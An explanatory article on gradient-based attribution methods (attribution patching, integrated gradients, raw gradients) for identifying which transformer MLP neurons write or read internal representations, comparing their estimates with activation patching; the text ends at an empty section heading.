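# Gradient-based attribution of representations to transformer MLP neurons, and how reliable it is

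## MLP neurons, representations and patching

Large language models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations these networks perform internally. They often begin by finding a representation, which is a direction or other simple shape in the network's internal activations that carries recognisable information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They then want to know which parts of the network produce the representation and which parts use it. Most candidates are MLP neurons, the individual units in a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. A large model has hundreds of thousands of these neurons.

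Researchers can search all of these neurons at once with gradient-based attribution. They pick a number they care about, compute its derivative with respect to every neuron's value, and rank the neurons by the result. In activation patching, the slower alternative, they overwrite one neuron's value, rerun the model and measure what changes. The gradient method is usually an approximation to patching, so its reliability depends on how good the approximation is.

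### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector of numbers, the embedding, and passes it through the layers. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After $L$ layers, at one token position, it equals

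$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\right),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and the other terms are whatever the blocks of layer $l$ added. At the end a final matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

Since the stream is a sum, its projection $x^{(L)} \cdot u$ onto any unit vector $u$ is exactly the sum of the projections of the separate terms. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream until a later block cancels it, so information visible at layer 20 may have entered at layer 3.

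Writing the residual stream as a sum shows what each term contributed, but it does not predict what would follow if one of them changed. This limit matters for all gradient-based work. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on Columbia University's computer science site, describes what happens when someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream at one layer. Every block after that receives a changed input and, being nonlinear, adds something different from before, so the stream at a later layer does not simply shift by $v$. The note concludes that additivity gives researchers no significant leverage. That seems too harsh for accounts of a single fixed run, where the sum is exact, but it is right about interventions.

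### Where the neurons sit

Write $\hat{x}$ for the stream after the normalisation step that precedes the MLP block. Leaving out bias terms, the plain form of the block is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot \hat{x}\right).$$

Each neuron $i$ has an input weight vector, and the dot product of that vector with $\hat{x}$ is the neuron's pre-activation. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activation into the post-activation $a_i$, which scales the neuron's output weight vector. The block adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream. Common choices for $\sigma$ are ReLU, which is $\max(0,z)$; GELU, which is $z$ times the standard normal cumulative probability of $z$; and Swish, which is $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $z$. GELU and Swish are smooth and dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. *A Primer on the Inner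 Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for the value after the nonlinearity, which is the usual sense.

Most recent models use a gated form instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLP blocks whose hidden values are products of two projections of the input. In the variant that he named SwiGLU, the output formula stays the same and the activation becomes

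$$a_i = \text{Swish}\!\left(w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot \hat{x}\right)\left(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot \hat{x}\right).$$

The block now needs three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per block from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. After full pre-training, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. He offered no explanation for the gain. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated variant, used in models including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral.

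The definition of a neuron carries over to gated MLPs. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) takes the neuron's activation to be the product that multiplies the neuron's row of the output matrix. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or contribute nothing. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add its output vector or subtract it. Reversing the signs of both $w^{\text{in}}_i$ and $w^{\text{out}}_i$ leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a negative activation can only be interpreted together with the output vector.

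Elhage and colleagues estimate that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a separate value at every token position. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares two numbers, two blocks alone contained 37,888 neurons to score.

### Why neurons, and what they respond to

The values inside an MLP block form a vector that can be described in any coordinates, but the block's nonlinearity gives a reason to use the neurons. In a network with no nonlinearity, $xW_1W_2$, we can insert a rotation $O$ followed by its inverse to get $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$. This changes the hidden coordinates but not the output, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another. With a nonlinearity $\sigma$ between the two matrices, the two rotations no longer cancel, because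 $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately and rotating before it is not the same as rotating after it. The elementwise product in a gated block also prevents them from cancelling. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream carry some special significance in real models. In theory, the stream should have no privileged basis, since blocks only multiply it by matrices and add to it. The paper provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, the optimiser used in training, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

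A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated features of the input. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an early measurement by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that spans several neurons and is nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by training classifiers that could use only a handful of neurons. They found that early layers relied on combinations of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers they found neurons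 that seemed dedicated to a single contextual feature, such as the text being Python code, though they thought their methods could not yet support firm claims of this kind.

Gated neurons can have one trigger for each sign. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 30 whose strongest positive examples are the English pronoun "it" and whose strongest negative examples are various Russian nouns and pronouns. A high attribution score for such a neuron on English agreement sentences says little about its role elsewhere. (Whether features learned by a separate model make better units than neurons is an empirical dispute of its own.)

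### How researchers identify a representation

The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property, the probe finds a plane that separates the two classes, and researchers use the vector perpendicular to that plane as the property's direction. The difference of means takes less computation. It subtracts the average activation over examples without the property from the average over examples with it. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. If the prompts differ mainly in one respect, the leading components may correspond to that difference.

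Some information needs more than one direction to represent. For a number $n$ that a model may represent periodically, researchers can fit a circle by regressing the activations on $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ for some period $T$. Adding a third axis for $n$ itself turns the circle into a helix. The representation in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* is simpler, a plane spanned by two directions.

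All of these methods show that information is present, and none shows where it came from. A probe receives the total of everything that earlier blocks added and has no access to the separate terms. Nor does it show that anything later in the network depends on the information. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a highly accurate probe establishes only a correlation between activations and labels. Part of the gap closes when researchers intervene on the representation itself. They replace only the component of the stream along $u$ with its value from another input,

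$$x' = x + \left((x_{\text{other}} - x)\cdot u\right)u,$$

and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. If it does, the direction plays some causal role. The neurons on either side of it are still unknown.

### Writing and reading

"Which neurons contribute to this representation?" has two meanings, and the answers can be entirely different sets of neurons.

Attributing a representation to neurons can mean finding the neurons that write it. These neurons are at or before the layer where researchers found the representation, and the quantity to explain is the representation itself, for instance the projection of the residual stream onto $u$. A neuron at the same token position directly adds $a_i\,(w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot u)$ to that projection. It may also affect the projection indirectly, by changing what a later attention head copies or what a later MLP block computes, and its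 output weights alone don't show this effect.

The other meaning concerns the neurons that read the representation. These neurons come after it in the model, and the quantity to explain is usually something in the model's output, such as the difference between two logits. Input weights that point along $u$ suggest that a neuron reads the representation but don't establish it, because a neuron's activation in a gated block is a product of two factors, and the other factor may be near zero on the prompts in question. A neuron is a reader in the full sense if its activation changes when the representation changes and that change affects the output.

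Subject-verb agreement shows how a neuron's label depends on the choice of representation. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), an attention head in layer 13 writes the grammatical number of the subject into a single direction, which neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP block reads. When the neuron's activation is positive, its output vector promotes plural verb forms and suppresses singular ones, and when it is negative, it does the reverse. The neuron can therefore be described as reading subject number or as writing a preference for one verb form. Neurons can also come before the attention head. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces the main channel for agreement in the open model pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head, and describes neurons by the head they write to.

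A neuron can read and write the same direction. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 models and found many "enrichment" neurons, which detect a direction and add more of it, mostly in early to middle layers. In later layers, the balance shifted towards "depletion" neurons, which detect a direction and remove it.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* tested for neurons that read the plane by inserting the plane's contents from another run while holding selected later neurons at the values they had before the insertion. If the inserted information has to pass through those neurons, holding them fixed should block it. The paper did this with 12 neurons that ranked highly whichever of the two numbers changed, and with 12 random neurons for comparison.

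### Activation patching and ablation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) introduces patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts of the model that handle the landmark, one picks a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", that differs in little besides the landmark. One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. One then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen activation with the saved value, and lets the rest of the model recompute. Finally, one compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the untouched Colosseum run.

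The Louvre run, which supplies the activation, is the source run. The Colosseum run, which receives it, is the destination run. If $m$ is the target score, the number whose change is of interest, the effect of patching neuron $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = m\!\left(\text{destination},\ a_i \leftarrow a_i^{\text{source}}\right) - m(\text{destination}).$$

Suppose $m$ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If $m$ is 5 in the unpatched destination run, and inserting one neuron's value from the Louvre run lowers it to 4.2 (invented numbers), that neuron's effect is −0.8. The target score can also be internal, such as a projection onto a probe direction, which suits a search for neurons that write a representation.

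The literature does not use "source" and "destination" uniformly. Work on "interchange interventions", another name for the same technique, calls the destination the base. Many papers instead distinguish a clean run, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, from a corrupted run, on which it does not. Either can be the destination. Patching from corrupted into clean is called noising, and it tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour. Patching from clean into corrupted is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues call the corrupted input the "source" in both cases, so in their account of denoising, the "source" run is the one modified. In Heimersheim and Nanda's convention, the source always supplies the value and the destination receives it, whichever of the two is clean.

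Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, so it needs no second prompt. The value is zero in zero ablation and the average over a dataset in mean ablation. The average is a little less arbitrary, because zero is not generally a neutral value for a neuron. Ablation removes everything the activation carried, including the fact that the text is in English or that a place name should come next, whereas patching from the Louvre prompt changes only what differs between the two landmarks. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead pick out the parts of the model that track language. Researchers disagree about the best set-up, but any patching result is relative to the pair of prompts used.

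Exact patching needs a separate run for every neuron. For the two MLP blocks in the number-comparison study, that would mean 37,888 runs for one pair of prompts at one token position. A single backward pass instead gives the derivative $\partial m/\partial a_i$ for every neuron. If neuron $i$'s activation rises by a very small amount $\varepsilon$, $m$ changes by roughly $\varepsilon$ times this derivative. However, the derivative describes the model only near the neuron's current activation, and a patch may move the activation far from that value.

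## How gradients rank the neurons behind a representation

A gradient-based search ranks neurons using two runs of a model. Researchers choose a target score $m$, run the model on a source prompt and a destination prompt, and save every neuron's activation in both runs. They then backpropagate once from $m$. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network, and in training it computes derivatives with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the backward pass computes $\partial m/\partial a_i$, the derivative of $m$ with respect to each neuron's activation at each token position.

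Researchers combine the derivatives and activations into a score for every neuron, sum or average the scores over positions and prompt pairs, and sort the neurons by the result. Most of these scores are estimates, so researchers finally patch or ablate the top neurons and measure the actual effect. The ranking depends heavily on the choice of $m$ and on the formula that turns derivatives into scores.

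### Choosing the target score

To find the neurons that write a representation with direction $u$, researchers backpropagate from $m = u \cdot r$, where $r$ is the residual stream at the layer and token position where they found the direction. Backpropagation reaches only earlier parts of the model, so any neuron with a nonzero derivative may help write the representation.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* applied this to the chat model Gemma-2-2b-it, in which a single direction controls whether the model refuses a request. The target was the projection onto that direction at layer 15, on the last token of the prompt template. The study computed the gradient of this projection at layer 5 and took its dot product with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to break activations into a large set of more interpretable features,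 called latents. The same calculation works for neurons if a neuron's output vector replaces the latent's direction.

A plain projection has a gradient even where a more elaborate detector's output is flat. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also uses an inner product as the target when it traces autoencoder features back to layers and attention heads. The autoencoder's own output would be a poor target because a gate sets most features to zero, and a feature at zero passes no gradient back. The inner product has a gradient whether or not the gate is open. Similarly, a probe's linear score is a better target than its probability, which hardly changes once it is close to 0 or 1.

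In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method of that name, Nanda favours targets inside the model for a different reason. He expects the linear estimate to get worse the farther a neuron is from where $m$ is computed, and a target in the middle of the model keeps that distance short.

Readers come after the representation, so finding them takes a different arrangement. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the source prompt might ask for the larger of 60 and 10, and the destination prompt for the larger of 3 and 10. The study patched the plane that encodes the two numbers from the source run into the destination run. The model then answered 3, because the patch changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number and left the number at that position alone. The target score was therefore the logit for the first digit of 3 minus the logit for the first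 digit of 10. (The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, processes numbers one digit at a time.)

The study scored each neuron in the next two MLP blocks by

$$s_i = \left(a_i^{\text{unpatched}} - a_i^{\text{patched}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i},$$

where both activations come from the destination prompt and the derivative comes from the patched run. This estimates how $m$ would change if neuron $i$ went back to its earlier value while the representation stayed patched. A neuron that does not respond to the plane scores zero, however strongly it affects the answer. A neuron that responds but has no influence on the answer also scores zero. The neurons that carry the patched information forward get negative scores, because undoing their response lowers $m$.

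Many studies use a plain logit difference as the metric $m$ instead of starting from a representation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, to see whether different kinds of reasoning use different neurons. The paper illustrates the method with the prompts "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", where $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the choice of verb depends on that activation. Such neurons can lie anywhere between the changed word and the answer. Some may write a representation of grammatical number, some may read it, and others may affect the verb by a route that bypasses it. The scores would not distinguish neurons on that route from the rest.

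A logit difference is also a kind of projection. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, write the difference between the logits for "she" and "he" as $n \cdot y$, where $y$ is the vector of all logits and $n$ has a 1 for "she", a −1 for "he" and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $n$ by the transpose of the model's final matrix gives a direction in the last layer's residual stream, and the logit difference is the projection of the stream onto that direction, apart from the final normalisation. They carry the direction backwards through earlier blocks, replacing nonlinear parts with their derivatives, and study the resulting gradients as features. The targets $u \cdot r$ and a logit difference therefore differ mainly in how deep in the model they are placed.

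Nanda recommends the logit difference as the output score for tasks with two candidate answers and advises against probabilities. A patch that recovers half of a logit difference can leave the probability almost unchanged. In *AtP*, a systematic study of attribution patching from Google DeepMind, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead used the negative log probability of the correct token. They acknowledged that a logit difference might suit the gradient method better because it is linear in the final logits, but they objected that it depends on the choice of wrong answer, which may mean little when several completions are plausible.

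### Targets on a circle

A circle takes two directions to describe, so researchers have to decide which quantity to differentiate. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the circle's plane, and let $r$ here be the residual stream minus the circle's centre. The coordinates are $c = u_1 \cdot r$ and $s = u_2 \cdot r$, and the angle $\theta$ is the direction of the point $(c, s)$ as seen from the centre. Their gradients with respect to the stream are

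$$\nabla c = u_1, \qquad \nabla s = u_2, \qquad \nabla\theta = \frac{c\,u_2 - s\,u_1}{c^2 + s^2}.$$

The gradients of the coordinates $c$ and $s$ are constant. The gradient of the angle $\theta$ is perpendicular to the radius, so a neuron that only moves the residual stream directly outwards scores zero for $\theta$, even though it changes $c$ or $s$. This is useful when the angle carries the information, such as a number's last digit on a circle with period 10.

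However, the denominator makes the angle unstable near the centre. At a distance $\rho = \sqrt{c^2+s^2}$ from the centre, the gradient of $\theta$ has length $1/\rho$. At a distance of 10, a neuron that adds 0.1 at right angles to the radius turns the angle by about 0.6 degrees, as the gradient predicts. At a distance of 0.05, the gradient predicts that the same neuron turns the angle by about 115 degrees, but the true turn is about 63. The gradient changes sign across the centre, where the angle is undefined. A few prompts whose activations fall near the centre can therefore dominate an average over a dataset.

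Differentiating $c$ and $s$ separately avoids this and takes two backward passes. The angle's derivative for neuron $i$ can then be computed as $(c\,\partial s/\partial a_i - s\,\partial c/\partial a_i)/\rho^2$, which can be trusted where $\rho$ is large enough. Researchers who know where the source and destination runs lie on the circle can also project onto the straight line between those two points, which makes the target a single fixed direction again.

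### The derivative of one neuron

Let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the residual stream just after some MLP block. Neuron $i$ in that block adds $a_i w^{\text{out}}_i$ to the stream, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} = g \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i.$$

The derivative is large when the neuron's output vector is long or points along the direction in which $m$ rises fastest.

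The simplest case arises when researchers read the representation straight after the neuron's own MLP block, at the same token position and with no normalisation in between. If $r_0$ stands for everything in the stream except that block's output, then

$$u \cdot r = u \cdot r_0 + \sum_j a_j \left(u \cdot w^{\text{out}}_j\right).$$

The derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $u \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i$, which does not depend on any activation. The target is a straight-line function of $a_i$, so the gradient describes it at every value and not only nearby. Replacing the destination activation with the source activation changes $m$ by exactly

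$$\left(a_i^{\text{source}} - a_i^{\text{dest}}\right)\left(u \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i\right).$$

This is both the true effect of activation patching and the attribution patching score. In this case, computing it requires only the weights and the two saved activations, with no backward pass. *RACE* (2026), a method for scoring neurons, also works without gradients, but it projects each neuron's weighted output onto the total output of the neuron's own block. Its score therefore measures agreement with the block's output rather than with a representation that the researcher chose.

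The estimate is no longer exact if a normalisation step comes between the neuron and the target, because changing one activation then also changes the factor that divides the whole stream. Normalisation may matter less for the direction of the gradient. Dunefsky and Cohan found cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between gradients computed with and without it. But the gradient's length depends on the size of the stream, so scores from different prompts may be on somewhat different scales.

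Neurons in earlier blocks also lack an exact formula. Their output reaches $u \cdot r$ directly through the stream and indirectly through every block in between. The gradient $g$ is $u$ plus a term for the indirect routes, and that term only linearly approximates what those blocks do. Gradients are still most useful for these neurons. Kramár and colleagues point out that direct effects are easy to compute exactly for every component, but that they miss components that matter only through later computation. When $m$ is a score computed from the last token's logits, a neuron at any earlier position has no direct effect.

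### Four scores

The simplest score is the raw gradient, $\partial m/\partial a_i$, which estimates how much $m$ would change if the neuron's activation rose by one unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the same idea to image classifiers in 2013, differentiating a class score with respect to every pixel and mapping the sizes of the gradients to show which pixels the score was most sensitive to. A raw gradient needs only one prompt, and it can be large even for a neuron that is inactive on that prompt. This makes it suitable for finding ways to change a model's behaviour. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used raw gradients on prompts that the model answered but that the researchers had written to be close to the border of refusal, such as "Develop a strategy for hugging a person".

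Gradient times activation, $a_i\,\partial m/\partial a_i$, estimates how much the neuron contributes to $m$ on a given prompt. It is a linear estimate of how far $m$ would fall if the neuron were set to zero (zero ablation), and it would be exact if $m$ were linear in $a_i$. Nanda applied the same formula to attention heads' weights on earlier tokens and found it convenient because it needs no second prompt. But, as with ablation, the score also includes the effects of general processing that a matched prompt would cancel out.

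Attribution patching replaces the activation with the difference between two runs:

$$\left(a_i^{\text{source}} - a_i^{\text{dest}}\right)\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\text{dest}}.$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of $m$ around the destination run, and it estimates the effect $\Delta_i$ that activation patching would measure. A neuron with the same activation in both runs scores zero. Nanda worked on the method at Anthropic in February and March 2022. According to Kramár and colleagues, researchers including Molchanov and colleagues in 2017 had already used similar expansions to prune neural networks. RelP, a later variant, keeps the activation difference but changes the rules of the backward pass.

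Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the single derivative with an average along a path:

$$\left(a_i^{\text{source}} - a_i^{\text{dest}}\right)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right|_{a^{\text{dest}} + \alpha\left(a^{\text{source}} - a^{\text{dest}}\right)} d\alpha.$$

In practice, researchers average the derivative at several points between the two ends. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG in 2017 for the inputs of a network, with a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. For neurons, the path can move a whole group of activations together, such as all the neurons in one MLP block. The scores over the group then add up to the total change in $m$, which is called the summation property here.

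IG of this kind divides a known total among neurons rather than predicting the effect of changing each neuron alone. If the path moved only neuron $i$, the integral would equal the exact patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But each neuron would then need its own path, and the search would be no faster than patching.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan adapted IG to hidden neurons in 2018 under the name conductance. Their path runs through the network's inputs, and the neuron's activation changes as the input does. The score is

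$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

so each derivative counts in proportion to how fast the neuron is changing at that point on the path. A neuron that rises along the way and then returns to its starting value can still have a nonzero conductance, whereas the endpoint difference in the IG formula would give it zero.

Recent papers still use these older formulas. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares newer techniques with IG and with input times gradient, and runs IG on MLP neurons as well as on larger components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a version of attribution patching with IG to score the connections between attention and MLP blocks.

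### A worked example

The example below uses invented activations and derivatives for three neurons to show how far the rankings can disagree. Here $m$ is a projection read straight after the neurons' own MLP block, so each derivative is the same in both runs.

| Neuron | Derivative | Source activation | Destination activation | Derivative × source activation | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
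| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Ranking the neurons by the size of the raw gradient gives the order A, C, B. Gradient times source activation gives B, A, C, and attribution patching gives B, C, A.

Neuron A has the largest derivative and adds 0.4 to the projection in both runs. Because it adds the same amount each time, it explains none of the difference between the two prompts, and attribution patching ranks it last. Someone who wanted to push the model along this direction might still pick A, because a one-unit change in its activation changes the projection the most.

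Neuron C has an output vector that points against the direction. It is less active in the source run than in the destination run, so inserting its source value reduces its negative contribution and raises $m$ by 0.4. The derivative times the source activation alone is only −0.1, which makes C look unimportant. The derivative times the destination activation is −0.5, which would rank C first.

IG gives the same scores as attribution patching here because the derivative is constant along the path. The three scores add up to 1.0, the amount the projection rises when all three neurons take their source values.

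A raw-gradient ranking also partly reflects how training happened to divide each neuron's scale between its input and output weights, even though this division has no effect on the model's behaviour. In a SwiGLU block, multiplying a neuron's $w^{\text{in}}$ by ten and dividing its $w^{\text{out}}$ by ten makes its activation ten times larger and the derivative ten times smaller, without changing any output. This would reduce neuron A's raw gradient from 0.8 to 0.08 and move it from first place to last. Its other two scores would not change, because they multiply the derivative by an activation or by a difference between activations.

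### What it costs

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of the number of neurons, while exact patching takes one forward pass for each neuron at each token position. Kramár and colleagues count about 2.7 billion of these neuron-position pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. At one forward pass per second, patching them all would take about 85 years for a single pair of prompts.

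Nanda calculated the speed-up for attention heads in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. On a 100-token prompt, its 1,200 heads give 120,000 combinations of head and position. He assumed that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of four forward passes and is about 30,000 times faster. The same calculation for the model's roughly 307,000 MLP neurons gives a speed-up of more than 7 million. Nanda concedes that these comparisons are somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each component at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the components that mattered.

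The other scores take similar amounts of compute. IG needs a forward and a backward pass for every point on its path, so twenty points take roughly twenty times as much compute as one, regardless of the number of neurons. Ranking the readers in the number-comparison study takes one extra forward pass, for the run with the patched plane. Exact patching of the same 37,888 neurons on the study's 128 ranking examples would have taken more than 4.8 million forward passes. The derivatives for single neurons can be very small, and the model ran in 16-bit precision, so the study multiplied the target by 100 before backpropagating, which is a standard way to keep small derivatives from rounding to zero.

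### Combining positions and prompts

Some studies score neurons at only one token position, as Han and colleagues did with the last token of the prompt. Others add up each neuron's scores over all positions. With attribution patching, this sum is a linear estimate of the effect of patching the neuron at every position at once. Nanda points out that scores also add up within a layer, so an MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. Scores do not add up across layers, because part of an earlier neuron's effect passes through later neurons, and the sum would count that part twice.

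Summing gradients over tokens can also hide a latent that matters at one token. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* summed raw gradients over all the tokens in the prompt and lists this among its limitations.

When we combine scores over prompt pairs, the ranking can depend on whether we take absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose neuron P scores +1 on one pair and −1 on another, while neuron Q scores +0.4 on both. If we average first, P's strong but opposite effects cancel, so P gets 0 and ranks below Q, which gets 0.4. If we take absolute values first, P gets 1 and ranks above Q, which still gets 0.4.

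Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative estimates on different prompt pairs do not cancel and make a neuron look unimportant. However, they define the true effect as the absolute value of the average. By this definition P has no effect, although their estimate would rank it above Q. The mismatch does limited harm in their procedure, because they patch the top neurons afterwards and would find that P's effects cancel. They also observed a few components that mattered only for one particular name. Averaging over many names makes such a component look minor, whether they take absolute values before or after.

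*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* takes the absolute value of each token's score before averaging over tokens, so its scores measure how strongly a layer or attention head affects a feature in either direction. If applied to neurons, this method would not distinguish a neuron that writes a representation from one that removes it.

Han and colleagues summed the signed scores over all examples of a task, considered only neurons with positive totals, and selected the top 0.1 percent (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). This is reasonable for finding neurons that support the right answer, but it leaves out neurons that consistently oppose it, as well as neurons like P.

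Signed sums work only if $m$ has a consistent meaning across prompt pairs. Suppose the source prompt has a plural subject in half of the pairs and a singular one in the other half, and $m$ is always the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A neuron that tracks grammatical number will get positive scores in one half and negative scores in the other, so its total will be close to zero. Defining $m$ as the logit of the right answer for the source prompt minus the logit of the right answer for the destination prompt prevents this cancellation.

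### Checking the top of the list

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses. He advises researchers to check the top $N$ components with activation patching or follow up with more rigorous tests. For this purpose, he considers false negatives much worse than false positives. One extra run shows that a false positive has little effect, but a neuron with a large effect and a low rank goes unnoticed because nobody patches the neurons at the bottom of the list.

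His own evidence came mainly from attention heads. He compared the two methods in GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The estimates were good for attention heads and the outputs of most layers, but bad for the full residual stream and the first MLP block. He had no results for individual neurons and wrote that the method "could totally fail" there. He also guessed that it would do badly wherever a few MLP blocks accounted for most of the effect.

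Kramár and colleagues made the check a standard part of the search and called it verification. They patch components one at a time, from the highest absolute score down, which takes one forward pass per component and prompt pair. They also recommend scoring a neuron by its value after the nonlinearity, because $m$ is closer to a linear function of that value than of the value before it, which makes the gradient estimate more accurate. Exact patching gives the same result with either value.

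Other studies test the top neurons as a group. The number-comparison study ranked neurons on one set of examples, then held the top $k$ fixed on 400 different examples. This guards against rankings that fit only the data that produced them. The study varied $k$ from 1 to 3,000 and used two random sets of each size for comparison. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of their top neurons with values from the alternative prompt and measured the loss of accuracy. They tested each set of neurons on tasks other than the one used to rank them, because they considered an effect on the same task trivial.

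The refusal study used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. The researchers added a top-ranked latent's direction at layer 5 and checked whether the model began to refuse a request it had previously answered. Steering is a fair test of a raw gradient because the gradient estimates what would happen if a latent or neuron became more active. However, steering does not show that the latent influenced the model's response to the original prompt.

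## Why a gradient score can differ from the effect of an intervention

Attribution patching assumes that the target score $m$ changes linearly with the activation, so its error depends on how far the patch moves the activation and how much the slope of $m$ changes over that distance. Some scores are misleading for reasons other than this linear approximation, and exactly patching one neuron at a time gives the same result.

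### The error of a linear estimate

Let $\delta$ be the change that a patch makes to the activations $a$, let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ in the destination run, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. By Taylor's theorem,

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + R.$$

The left side is the exact patching effect and $g\cdot\delta$ is the attribution patching estimate, so the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta + R$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the remainder by writing it as

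$$R = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\delta^{\top}\left[H(a+t\delta) - H(a)\right]\delta\,dt.$$

If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $K$ along the path, the bracket has size at most $Kt\lVert\delta\rVert$. Since $\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = 1/6$, it follows that $|R| \le K\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$.

When an intervention changes a single neuron's activation by $\delta$, the gradient estimate of the effect is $g\delta$, where $g$ is the slope. The main part of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the second derivative, so the relative error is about $|h\delta/2g|$, which doubles when $\delta$ doubles. The relative error is also large when $g$ is close to zero, so a neuron with a low score for this reason may be a false negative.

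The bound on $R$ is useful only for small changes. Zhang and Wang calculate that the third derivative of GELU never exceeds 0.779 in absolute value. If $m$ were the output of one GELU, changing its input by 0.5 would leave a remainder of at most 0.016. For a change of 5, the bound is 16, which rules out almost nothing.

They also estimated $K$ for attention heads. In GPT-2, the median $K$ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which fits Nanda's expectation that the linear estimate gets worse with distance from the target. Gemma-2-2B had no steady trend, so the pattern may depend on the architecture.

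### Saturation

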